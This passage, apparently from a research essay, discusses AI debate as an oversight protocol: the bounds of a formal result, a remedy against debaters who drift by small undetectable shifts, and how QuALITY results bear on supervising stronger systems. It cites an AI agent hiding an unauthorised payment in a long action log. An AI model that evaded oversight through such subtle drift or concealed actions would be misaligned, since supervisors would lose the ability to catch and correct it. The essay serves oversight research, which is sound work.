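The formal result applies only to very long debates. Even for the least sensitive computations it covers, d is 150, so Δ must be below 1/2,400, and Δ²T reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps (this calculation is not in the paper and ignores a constant factor). Ordinary debaters have much more freedom because they choose whole passages and arguments instead of nudging probabilities. The bridge example is therefore more relevant to QuALITY than the theorem, but it is an illustration, not an experimental finding.

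The paper's partial remedy is to let the opponent challenge a persistent drift across many steps as well as a single bad report. An honest debater with a correct claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while a debater whose shifts are large enough for the new test to detect wins less than 1% of the time. The remedy requires more work from the judge and covers only shifts that keep going in the same direction.

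### What a result on QuALITY supports

A positive result on QuALITY is good evidence that a protocol can bring hidden information to a judge who can understand it. Some oversight of stronger systems also requires this. For example, an AI agent might produce a record of its actions that is far too long for a supervisor to read, although the supervisor would recognise an unauthorised payment on seeing the entry. Debaters could quote the entry, and software could confirm that it was genuine. The same result is weak evidence that the protocol would help a supervisor judge a proof they cannot follow. Tasks such as programming fall between these cases, because success depends on whether a critic can give the supervisor a simple way to check for a mistake that is otherwise difficult to recognise.

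Results from tasks where nothing is hidden from the judge also support debate's advantage over consultancy, but they show a much less consistent advantage over an unaided judge. A QuALITY result showing only that judges do better with debate than without help should therefore carry less weight as evidence about overseeing stronger systems.

A negative result is informative if the judge does well with the whole text, the debaters are skilled and their quotations are genuine. A protocol that fails under those conditions cannot reliably get evidence to a judge who would understand it, which is a bad sign for any task where the evidence is scattered. The protocol could still work for programming, because one failed test is enough to show that a program is wrong, while QuALITY's questions of interpretation may have no decisive passage. A failure with one weak judge, such as Gemma 7B, may also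 be due more to the judge than to the protocol.

Researchers could use QuALITY to test whether results from judges who lack information carry over to judges who lack ability. Some small models, such as Qwen3-1.7B, read poorly even with the full text. An experiment could give one of these models the whole story, have much stronger models debate in front of it, and compare its protocol gain with that of a good reader who cannot see the story. The questions and debaters would be the same, so a similar gain for both judges would be evidence that the results carry over. If only the good reader improved, QuALITY debates would mainly be evidence about how to convey a missing text.
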